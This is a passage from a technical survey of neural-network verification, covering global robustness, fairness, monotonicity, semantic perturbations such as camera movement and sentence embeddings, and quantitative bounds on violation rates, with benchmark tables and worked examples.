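where p, a and b each range over [−1, 1]. The shared number p moves both inputs together, while a and b move them separately by small amounts. The difference is 0.05(a − b), which always lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check that this description covers exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1.

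At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear program to check, for each pair of different classes, whether the first run could favour one class and the second run the other, each by the score difference that the confidence threshold requires. If this is impossible for every pair, the property holds. This test replaces the 2024 verifier's softmax approximation, which had produced false counterexamples on networks with five classes.

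If the result is undecided, the tool splits the range of p, a or b. Splitting p at zero gives two parts in which the inputs range over [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1]. These ranges overlap so that every close pair belongs to at least one part. Cutting the domain at 0.5 and examining each half would miss pairs that straddle the cut, such as (0.49, 0.51).

### What TwoSafe could prove

The table shows results for three networks, with limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. LHC classifies particles from detector data at CERN, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from sensor data. A time on its own means the tool proved the property.

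| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Threshold τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
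| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Timeout |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7 s |

The HAR proofs cover the network's entire normalised input space, [−1, 1]⁵⁶¹. The network has far too many inputs for input splitting, but TwoSafe completed the proofs without splitting anything. The 2024 verifier ran out of memory on every HAR query.

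The distance is very small, however. Each sensor value ranges from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is one two-thousandth of its range. At ε = 0.01, or one two-hundredth, the asymmetric proofs failed at every threshold in the table except 0.99. For images, a radius of 1/255, which is among the smallest in common use, is a similar fraction of the pixel range to ε = 0.01 here.

At least one failure at ε = 0.01 is a real violation rather than a missed proof. The counterexample at a threshold of 0.6 consists of two confident inputs with different labels, so it also violates the asymmetric condition. The correct answers at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are unknown.

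Training the HAR network with an L1 penalty probably helped, because the penalty discourages large absolute weights and so limits how quickly differences grow from layer to layer. The LHC network, trained without this penalty, has less than a sixth as many ReLUs, but TwoSafe could not prove either condition for it at a threshold of 0.7. The networks differ in their inputs and architecture too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

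The ACAS Xu results cover only part of that network's domain. In normalised units, the two angles range over intervals of width 1, but the distance varies by only 0.08 and each speed by 0.05. The symmetric condition required between 2,838 and 168,798 splits even on this smaller region. Most of the variation came from the threshold. Proving the asymmetric condition, for example, took three minutes at a threshold of 0.99 and almost two hours at 0.7.

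These ACAS Xu guarantees may also be vacuous, since they hold trivially if no input reaches the confidence threshold. To look for an input that does, TwoSafe runs the network at the centres of its zonotopes. It found one for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, where the check was inconclusive. One such input is enough to show that an asymmetric guarantee isn't vacuous, but the symmetric condition also holds trivially if only one class ever reaches the threshold.

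### Splitting on the difference

Bounds on the difference can still be too loose, so *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, adds a way to refine them. Its tool, SABRE, picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, according to which run has the larger pre-activation at that neuron. In the two-ReLU example, if x₁ − x₂ is larger in the first run, the ReLU's output can increase by at most the same amount. If it is smaller, the output can't increase. The bound on f is 0.2 in both cases, which is exact.

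SABRE isn't complete. Fixing the sign of a difference does not determine whether the ReLU is on or off in either run, so some error can remain after the tool has split on every neuron.

The experiments used 817 problems with the score-based version of global robustness. RaVeN, an earlier method that bounds differences without splitting, settled 115 of them. SABRE settled another 204, leaving more than 60% undecided. Together, the two methods settled 109 of 230 problems on ACAS Xu and 33 of 158 on the CIFAR network.

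In each image problem, both inputs came from a box of radius 2/256 to 12/256 around one photograph. The method compares pairs of inputs, as global robustness requires, but its guarantees for images are local and don't cover the whole pixel space.

The table shows how many additional CIFAR problems each kind of splitting settled after RaVeN failed. The paper tested two rules for choosing which ReLU to split when it treated the runs separately.

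| Largest distance between the inputs | Splitting runs separately, two rules | Splitting on differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 and 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 and 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 and 4 | 8 |

The time limit rose from 30 minutes to one hour and then two hours, yet the best result fell from 16 problems to 8. The boxes around the photographs generally grew along with the distance, so the decline reflects both the larger boxes and the larger distance.

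Another experiment varied the share of inputs that could change, using 45 problems at each level. It counted the unstable ReLUs among the 2,068 in the two copies of the network combined.

| Inputs that can change | Unstable ReLUs | Settled by splitting runs separately (better rule) | Settled by splitting on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 40 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 20 | 35 |
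| 100% | 406 | 17 | 24 |

The number of unstable ReLUs rose almost 24-fold when eight times as many inputs could vary. Splitting on differences left fewer problems unsolved than splitting the runs separately, but it still solved only about half when every input could vary.

### Fairness

Global fairness also compares two runs. A common definition requires that changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, never changes the classification when the other attributes stay the same or nearly the same. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes this from local individual fairness, which concerns one given person. It says the global property is harder to verify because a proof has to cover the entire input space, and it uses certified training to make networks fair from the start.

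If the other attributes must be identical, the two runs share every input except the sensitive one. Self-composition then doubles the number of ReLUs but adds almost no inputs. If the other attributes can differ slightly and vary continuously, the problem with decision boundaries returns, and verification again needs a confidence threshold.

Athavale and colleagues applied their 2024 verifier to a network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the tool found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds. It took almost three hours to prove fairness at 0.999.

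Because of the softmax approximation, they ran the original network on the counterexample and found that its real confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969, fair above 0.999, and undecided in between. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the tool found counterexamples at every threshold tested. For the German credit network, it proved fairness by gender and by age above a confidence of 0.5 in about ten seconds each.

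Such a proof covers only a narrow sense of fairness. Boetius and Leue point out that a network can satisfy the strict version by not receiving the sensitive attribute, which isn't enough to make decisions fair in practice. Other attributes may reveal much of the same information.

### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that regulators require this in credit scoring, insurance pricing and some clinical decisions, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. It also proves that checking monotonicity belongs to the same complexity class as certifying robustness. The check compares two runs of the network, which makes the query larger but not a fundamentally harder kind of problem.

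For ReLU networks, a verifier can avoid the second copy by bounding the slope of the output. In the two-ReLU network, let g₁ and g₂ be 1 if the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The slope along x₁ is g₁ + g₂, which is never negative. The slope along x₂ is g₁ − g₂, which can't be negative on the unit square because the first ReLU is always on there. If both ReLUs were unstable, the lower bound on g₁ − g₂ would be −1 and the verifier would have to split the problem.

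*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) applied this approach to ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons. Almost every neuron was unstable over the whole domain. In preliminary runs, an exact mixed-integer program did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with only 80 binary variables. The paper instead used input splitting with interval bounds, which gives the fraction of the domain where the rule is proved and the fraction where it fails.

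*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial project on wildfire detection, made its monotonicity queries much smaller by combining a background image with a target and varying only the target's intensity. Each query has one input variable, although the network receives a full image. A proof covers only one combination of background and target, so it does not establish monotonicity over the whole domain.

### Which global properties remain out of reach?

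The 2017 limit of a few dozen neurons no longer holds. TwoSafe proved a confidence-based property over all 561 input dimensions of a network with 500 ReLUs. It also confirmed that confident inputs exist, so the guarantee isn't vacuous.

Training that keeps the Lipschitz constant small also gives some image classifiers global guarantees over the entire pixel space, though it usually lowers accuracy. If that constant is 2 for every difference between two scores, as in the earlier example, the asymmetric condition holds for all images at a confidence threshold of 0.77 and a Euclidean distance of 0.6.

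Useful global guarantees still appear out of reach for conventionally trained image classifiers. TwoSafe's largest network has hundreds of ReLUs, while local verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. SABRE settled only about a fifth of its CIFAR problems, even though each covered a small box around a photograph.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. TwoSafe failed on a particle classifier with 80 ReLUs at a threshold of 0.7, and an exact monotonicity check did not finish on networks of similar size within its short time limit. Besides the number of neurons, the results depend on how quickly the outputs can change, how far apart the two inputs can be, and how many low-confidence answers the property leaves out.

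## Why are semantic properties hard to state and to prove?

Users of an image classifier usually want its answer to stay the same under changes they recognise as harmless, such as dimmer light or a slightly different camera angle. Enlarging a pixel ball to contain those changes doesn't work, because beyond a certain radius local robustness is false for every useful classifier.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of every image. A classifier that gives the label "dog" throughout a ball of radius 0.5 around a photograph of a dog must therefore label the grey image "dog", so it cannot also give the label "cat" throughout the same-sized ball around a photograph of a cat. The limit is lower for pictures that resemble each other. If a dog picture and a cat picture differ by at most 0.6 in any pixel, their average is within 0.3 of both, so the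 two balls overlap at a radius of 0.3.

A ball must often be far larger than that to include harmless changes. When a white shape on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels at its edge jump from 0 to 1. A ball around the original image must have a radius of 1 to include the shifted image, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

An attempt to prove a property of meaningful changes can fail for three reasons. The property may be false, as with the balls of radius 0.5, in which case a better verifier would only find the counterexample sooner. The property may be true but take too much computation to prove. Or nobody may be able to write down the set of inputs it concerns, so there is no query to run.

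### Changes with one or two parameters

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with values 0.3 and 0.5, and a brightness change raises both by the same amount δ, between 0 and 0.2. The possible pictures (0.3 + δ, 0.5 + δ) form a line segment. In the smallest box around this segment, the first pixel ranges over [0.3, 0.5] and the second over [0.5, 0.7] independently. A neuron's pre-activation x₂ − x₁ − 0.1 equals 0.1 everywhere on the segment, so its ReLU is stable. Over the box, the pre-activation ranges over [−0.1, 0.3], so the ReLU is unstable. The verifier must also cover pictures such as (0.5, 0.5), which no brightness change produces.

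Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, warn that such boxes cause too many false alarms, and instead use an earlier technique that adds a layer in front of the network to compute the pixels from δ. The verifier then has a single input variable regardless of the number of pixels, so input splitting becomes practical again.

The size of the parts still matters. If a part is too long, more ReLUs are unstable and the bounds become too loose for a proof. If the parts are too short, the verifier wastes time on thousands of easy proofs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool VeeP starts at the original picture and works outwards, choosing the length of each step from the results of the last few. It predicts two quantities:

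- The speed of the proof is the length proved divided by the time taken. VeeP models it as aδe^(−bδ), because the running time of the underlying verifier grows roughly exponentially with δ once the network or region is large.
- The margin is the verifier's lower bound on the correct class's score minus its highest upper bound on any other score. VeeP models it as another exponential function of δ, and the proof succeeds only if the margin is positive.

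VeeP then picks the fastest step that should still leave a positive margin. The speed formula peaks at δ = 1/b. With b = 100, that is a step of 0.01, but if the predicted margin reached zero at 0.006, VeeP would choose a step just below 0.006. If a step fails, it tries a shorter one. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen link the exponential shape of the margin to the number of non-linear neurons that the verifier has to approximate. VeeP adjusts to the effect of unstable ReLUs on the bounds without counting them.

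The table compares VeeP with a method that starts with the whole range and cuts it in half after each failure. The percentages show how much of the range up to the nearest known counterexample each method proved.

| Network | Neurons | Change | VeeP | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | Brightness | 100%, 2 min | 100%, 12 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | Brightness and contrast | 94%, 55 min | 59%, 86 min |
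| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | 311,000 | Brightness | 100%, 8 min | 100%, 32 min |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet | 444,000 | Hue | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 600,000 | Brightness | 92%, 130 min | 6%, 180 min |

These are large changes. The nearest counterexample for the CIFAR-10 network had an average brightness change of 0.42. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, that is more than 13 times the radius of 8/255 at which most certified classifiers perform poorly. Although the network is large, the input region has only one dimension.

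Adding a second parameter makes verification much slower. On the MNIST network, adding contrast to brightness raised VeeP's average time from 2 to 55 minutes, because the tool had to cover an area instead of a line. VeeP also doesn't use steps shorter than 10⁻⁵. If a proof fails at that length, the tool proceeds as if a counterexample exists, without having found one.

### Moving the camera

A brightness change affects every pixel in the same simple way, but when a camera turns, each pixel's value follows its own curve. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) shows one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign changing from black to white and then to grey as the camera turns by up to 10 degrees. An interval containing all of this pixel's values would cover most of the brightness scale.

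The MetaRoom benchmark uses pixel boxes anyway, and keeps them small by allowing only tiny camera movements, typically shifts of 10⁻⁵ metres or turns of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled 99 of its 100 queries in 2026, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6. A counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

A verifier would need about 2,000 ranges of this size to cover one degree of rotation, and 5,000 to cover 10 centimetres of movement. Either number is manageable for one photograph, but a camera can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. Covering one degree about each axis and 10 centimetres in each direction would take 2,000³ × 5,000³, or about 10²¹, regions.

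Durand and colleagues let the camera move much further by keeping the link between the camera's position and each pixel. They extend the method in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which was developed for rotations and similar changes within the image plane. For a flat object such as a road sign, a geometric formula maps each pixel of the new view to a point in the original photograph. The method calculates each pixel's value at several camera angles and fits straight lines below and above those values.

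A fitted line may cross the true curve between two of the calculated points, so it isn't a sound bound until it is corrected. The method calculates the correction from a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. Suppose an interval is 0.05 degrees wide, the lower line is 0.01 below the curve at one end and 0.03 below it at the other, and the gap changes by at most 2 per degree. The line can then rise above the curve by at most (−0.01 − 0.03 + 2 × 0.05)/2 = 0.03. Lowering the line by 0.03 makes it a sound bound, and cutting the interval into shorter pieces can reduce the correction. The verifier then receives pixel bounds that depend on the angle instead of a fixed interval for each pixel.

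The share of MNIST digits that Durand and colleagues could verify fell quickly as the camera turned further sideways:

| Largest turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

None of the MNIST queries at 5 degrees timed out, so running time doesn't explain the result there. Some digits must fail because the network misclassifies a turned view. Others may fail because the straight-line bounds still include images that no camera angle would produce. The published percentages don't separate the two causes. On traffic signs, the method certified no image for any of six kinds of movement, and 178 queries timed out.

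They also tested a network that reports to pilots whether a runway is visible. The method certified 16% of test images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. The contrast with MetaRoom's 99% is less surprising given that one degree is 4,000 times the typical MetaRoom turn and the runway network was not trained for robustness.

Even in this well-defined setting, someone has to decide what the property means. A turned camera captures things outside the original photograph, which the formula can't supply. Durand and colleagues verified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for turns of up to 2.5 degrees when they filled the gap with black, and 42% when they filled it with a mirror image of the existing picture. Neither filling is what the camera would have recorded. The formula for sideways shifts also assumes a flat scene in which no object hides another.

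### Proofs about images from a generator

No simple formula describes how a runway looks in different weather or how handwriting varies between people. A generative model, a network trained to produce images, can replace the formula. It turns a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, into an image, and changing z changes the image. If g is the generator and f the classifier, the verifier treats f(g(z)) as one network and checks a property for every z in a small box. This box has only a few dimensions, even though the images may have thousands of pixels.

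Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition work this way. The figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What varies | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Latent description of how a digit slants | The digit keeps its correct label | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| cGAN | A distance and 4 latent variables | The distance read from the image is close to the one requested | 8 | 12 | 1 |
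| Aircraft taxiing | 2 state and 2 latent variables | The controller stays close to a simple linear rule | 59 | 1 | 0 |

The distribution-shift benchmark follows the approach in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022). Its generator produces slanted versions of a clean digit, and the region is a ball around the average slant for that digit. In the taxiing benchmark, the two state variables are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. Two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. The generator turns these four variables into a camera image, which the controller uses to steer.

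Tools settled 152 of these 153 queries, so computation was hardly an obstacle. Splitting mattered more for taxiing than for distribution shift. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, proved only 14 of the 59 true properties for taxiing, but 53 of 64 for distribution shift.

A proof that relies on a generator covers only the images the generator can produce, and a real runway may have a puddle or a parked vehicle that those images never include. The generator can also slant a 1 until it looks like a 7, and the property then requires the wrong label. In the cGAN benchmark, the generator produces an image for a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. A counterexample shows that the two distances don't match, but not which network caused the mismatch.

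Defenders of the approach can point out that testing has the same limitation and covers far fewer images. That is a reason to use the proofs, but it doesn't make them complete. Avoiding the generator is a better answer where it is possible. Durand and colleagues present their geometric formula as a way to verify camera movements without a surrogate network, though it works only for changes that geometry describes. Engineers could also measure how closely the generator can reproduce real photographs left out of its training data, and researchers working on text have made a similar measurement. This would estimate how much of the world the proof covers, but it wouldn't prove anything about the rest.

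### Boxes around sentences

Small edits to a sentence don't form a continuous region, because no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Am I talking to a person?". Verifiers therefore work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings usually get similar lists. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) take a question, generate altered versions with the same meaning, embed them all, and draw the smallest box that contains the points. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

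The safeNLP benchmark applies this to two tasks. One network recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, which matters because recent laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions. Each network takes an embedding of 30 numbers and has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries within 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662.

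These results are hard to translate back into statements about language. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers inside the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding, so 662 refutations don't show that the network gets 662 questions wrong. A proof may likewise cover a region that contains almost no sentences besides the original one. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

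To measure the gap, they generated 144,500 altered versions of the chatbot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, mostly by changing characters or words, and counted how many fell inside the regions. Each cube is an ℓ∞ ball around the embedding of one original question. The table shows results for networks without robust training, obtained with the incomplete verifier ERAN.

| Regions | Chatbot: proved | Chatbot: new sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
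|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes gave the best verification results but were of little use because they contained almost no new sentences. For the medical questions, ERAN verified almost 98% of the cubes, but all 989 together contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Cubes ten times as wide, with 10³⁰ times the volume, contained far more sentences, but almost none of them were verified.

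Boxes shaped by altered sentences were a better compromise. In the medical dataset, they captured about as many new sentences as the larger cubes, and ERAN proved ten times as many of the boxes as of the cubes. Size alone is a poor guide to usefulness here. The chatbot boxes filled only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of a box around the whole dataset, yet contained nearly half of the new sentences.

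Better tools and training also increased the share of boxes that could be proved. The complete verifier Marabou proved 11.7% of the chatbot boxes and 61.6% of the medical ones. Adversarial training inside boxes of this kind raised these shares to 45.1% and 82.2%, and α,β-CROWN reached 88.4% on the medical network. For the medical questions, the single box for a whole class stayed at 0% on every network Casadio and colleagues trained.

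The counts of new sentences overstate coverage. They include sentences in boxes that the verifier could not prove, so the share with a guarantee is lower. Many of the new sentences also came from the same kinds of edits that shaped the boxes, and a user's question worded in an entirely different way may well fall outside every box.

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's embedding lies in a proved box, the network is certain to mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues recommend filtering the rephrased sentences with human judges and automatic similarity scores, and reporting how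 many wrong sentences the boxes contain.

The safeNLP properties also cover only one kind of mistake, labeling a positive sentence as negative. Every query requires the positive label, because the negative class consists of "all other sentences" and has no common meaning to draw a box around. A network that called every sentence a medical question would satisfy all the medical queries, and only ordinary accuracy tests on other sentences would expose the problem.

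### Concepts without a formal definition

A driver-assistance system should recognise every pedestrian, but, as with Albarghouthi's cats, nobody can define the set of images that show one. Published specifications replace the concept with something easier to define, often a labelled example. The YOLO benchmark in the 2026 competition, for instance, uses a network that draws rectangles around the objects it recognises. The property requires that, for every allowed perturbation of an image, the network still predicts the same object with enough confidence in at least one rectangle. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries. This property can be stated precisely because it does not require a description of the object, but it applies only near images that somebody has already chosen. It gives no assurance about a pedestrian whose unusual coat or wheelchair makes them look unlike anyone in those images.

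Another substitute is a second network. The cGAN benchmark uses one to estimate the distance in a generated image, and a similar network could classify whether an image contains a pedestrian. A verifier could then check that the detector and the second network give the same answer throughout a region. The proof would be only as reliable as the second network, and two networks trained on similar photographs may miss the same pedestrians. Durand and colleagues describe a related approach by Hanspal and Lomuscio, who state properties in the latent space of a learned encoder. Durand and colleagues call this approach very efficient but note that it modifies the network being verified.

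"Harmful advice" is harder still, because harm depends on more than the text. Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks whether it is safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine. The right answer depends on the drug, the dose and the patient's health, and the user may mention none of these. Their medical benchmark avoids this problem by checking only whether the network recognises a medical question. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verified networks of this kind could act as filters in front of larger language systems. Such a filter could send the painkiller question to a pharmacist or trigger a fixed warning, but verifying the filter would not establish whether the advice that follows is safe.

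## What can be guaranteed over a large region without a full proof?

A single counterexample makes a property false, even if the network behaves correctly on 99.9% of the region. A verifier can also run out of time after settling most of the region. Ordinary verification treats both cases as failures, but the partial results can support a weaker guarantee, such as a lower bound on the share of the region where the property holds.

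### Proving a share of the region

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in a region that break a property, measured by volume if the region is continuous. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) turns this into a property that a verifier can prove, which is that inputs that satisfy the original property fill at least a fraction p of the region, with p = 1 for an ordinary proof.

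Input splitting can give lower and upper bounds on the share of a region where a property holds. Consider the two-ReLU network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, with the property f ≤ 1.5. The property does not hold everywhere, because f reaches 2, but splitting the square into six boxes shows where it holds.

| x₁ | x₂ | Range of f | f ≤ 1.5? | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
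| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | Holds | 25% |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | Holds | 25% |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1.5] | Holds | 12.5% |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.5, 1] | [1, 1.75] | Undecided | 12.5% |
| [0.75, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1.5, 2] | Fails | 12.5% |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [1.5, 2] | Fails | 12.5% |

In the last two boxes, the property holds only on an edge, which has no area. The property therefore holds on between 62.5% and 75% of the square. The true share is 71.9%, and cutting the undecided box further would narrow the interval.

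The undecided boxes always lie along the surface where the property switches from true to false. Halving their width roughly halves the undecided share of the region, but with d inputs it multiplies the number of boxes along the surface by about 2^(d − 1). This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 2³⁰⁷¹ for a CIFAR-10 image, so the method scales as poorly with dimension as a full proof by input splitting.

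The proved set can have shapes other than boxes. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* constructs a set in which every input provably gives the desired output, so the set's volume is a lower bound on the total volume of such inputs. *When to Trust AI* (2023) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, in which one output must be at least as large as the other on at least 90% of the input square. The method proved that inequality on 94.3% of the square.

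### Why counting violations is harder than finding one

A single counterexample can answer an ordinary verification query, but computing the exact violation rate requires a verdict on every part of the region. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Finding one violation is NP-complete, like finding one such assignment. An exact count also shows whether any violation exists, but finding one violation doesn't reveal much about how many there are.

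Their exact algorithm uses a standard verifier to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains an acceptable input. If a box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats. On a small example with two inputs rounded to two decimal places, it counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 points. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) points out that this approach struggles on realistic problems because it must solve a verification query for every box.

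*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) avoids much of this computation by stopping before the count is exact. The algorithm uses CROWN to bound the output over each box, starting with the most probable undecided boxes. Whenever it stops, it gives a valid interval for the violation rate. The table shows its results for one property of three ACAS Xu networks.

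| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a GPU, while the times for the exact counts come from earlier experiments on more powerful hardware. An ordinary verifier would report only that all three networks break the property. The violation rates show that one network breaks it about fifteen times as often as another, which could help an engineer choose between networks or decide which one to retrain.

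### The largest safe ball around a point

Instead of measuring how much of a fixed region is safe, an engineer can start from a safe input and ask how far the safe region extends. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, search for the nearest input that breaks the property. With c as the centre and f(x) > 0 as the property, they solve

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0

as a mixed-integer program. The distance to the solution is the radius of the largest ball around c whose interior is free of violations. This gives the critical radius in one optimisation problem, without testing a series of radii.

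Moving the centre can produce a larger ball. Suppose a network with one input is safe between −1 and 3. The largest safe ball around 0 has a radius of 1, because of the violation at −1. If the search also finds the violation at 3, it can move the centre to the midpoint, 1, where the radius is 2. LEVIS-α repeats this step in several directions. On a network with three inputs that predicts power flows in an electrical grid, the method found balls with radii 3 to 9 times those found by two methods that kept the centre fixed.

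LEVIS-β builds a union of many safe balls. It places each new centre just inside the edge of a known ball, so the centre is guaranteed to be safe, and then finds the largest safe ball around that centre. The union can follow a curved or irregular safe region that no single ball would fit. In the power-flow experiment, most balls were small and lay near the boundary of the safe region.

On MNIST, most of the balls had radii below 0.07, so even billions of them would cover almost none of the pixel space. The networks were also small, with three layers and 894 neurons.

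Chehade and colleagues sped up the search on image networks by using a solver that finds the true minimum only under certain conditions. If the solver stops at a violation that isn't the nearest one, the radius is too large and the ball contains a counterexample. The reported errors were small (0.004 on MNIST and 0.0009 on CIFAR-10), but each ball would still need a separate check for its certificate to be sound.

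### Probabilities under a stated distribution

A violation rate weights every part of the region equally, although aircraft may reach some states far more often than others. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm can also weight each box by its probability, if there is a formula for that probability. This gives a proven bound on how often the network fails if inputs follow the assumed distribution.

They used this to verify demographic parity, a fairness condition that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. A common version requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the advantaged group's rate. Suppose the algorithm shows that the disadvantaged group's rate is between 40% and 44% and the advantaged group's rate is between 48% and 50%. The ratio is then at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which proves the condition without computing either rate exactly.

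The hardest tests used US census data and networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With one layer of ten neurons, the algorithm verified parity between the sexes for up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes. With eight variables, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, it exceeded the one-hour limit. Network size mattered much less. With four variables, the running time hardly changed for networks of up to 10,000 neurons, though Boetius and colleagues note that the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may not have learned more complex boundaries.

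Such a proof covers the whole input space, but only on average. It allows cases where changing only a person's sex changes the decision, which the individual fairness properties discussed under global robustness forbid. It also depends on a statistical model of how age, education and other attributes occur together, so the guarantee no longer applies if the people who use the system differ from that model. The implementation also doesn't account for rounding errors.

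### What random testing can guarantee

Sampling can bound a failure rate without any analysis of the network. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 samples without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This bound does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

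The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a simple classifier's score margin is an equally weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, apart from the signs of the weights, and each pixel can change by up to ε. If an attacker moves every pixel in the harmful direction, the margin falls by 3,072 units, where a unit is ε times the size of one weight. If the pixels change at random, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the margin is only 32 units. A margin of 1,000 units would survive practically any number of random tests, but an attacker could overturn it by changing each pixel by a third of ε.

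Researchers have combined sampling with methods that locate safe inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many inputs satisfy a property, with a controlled error, for binarized networks. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents ε-ProVe, which returns boxes of inputs that are very likely to be almost entirely safe. In one test that required each box to be at least 99.5% safe, an exact count found violations in only 2 of the 252 boxes, making up less than 0.05% of each.

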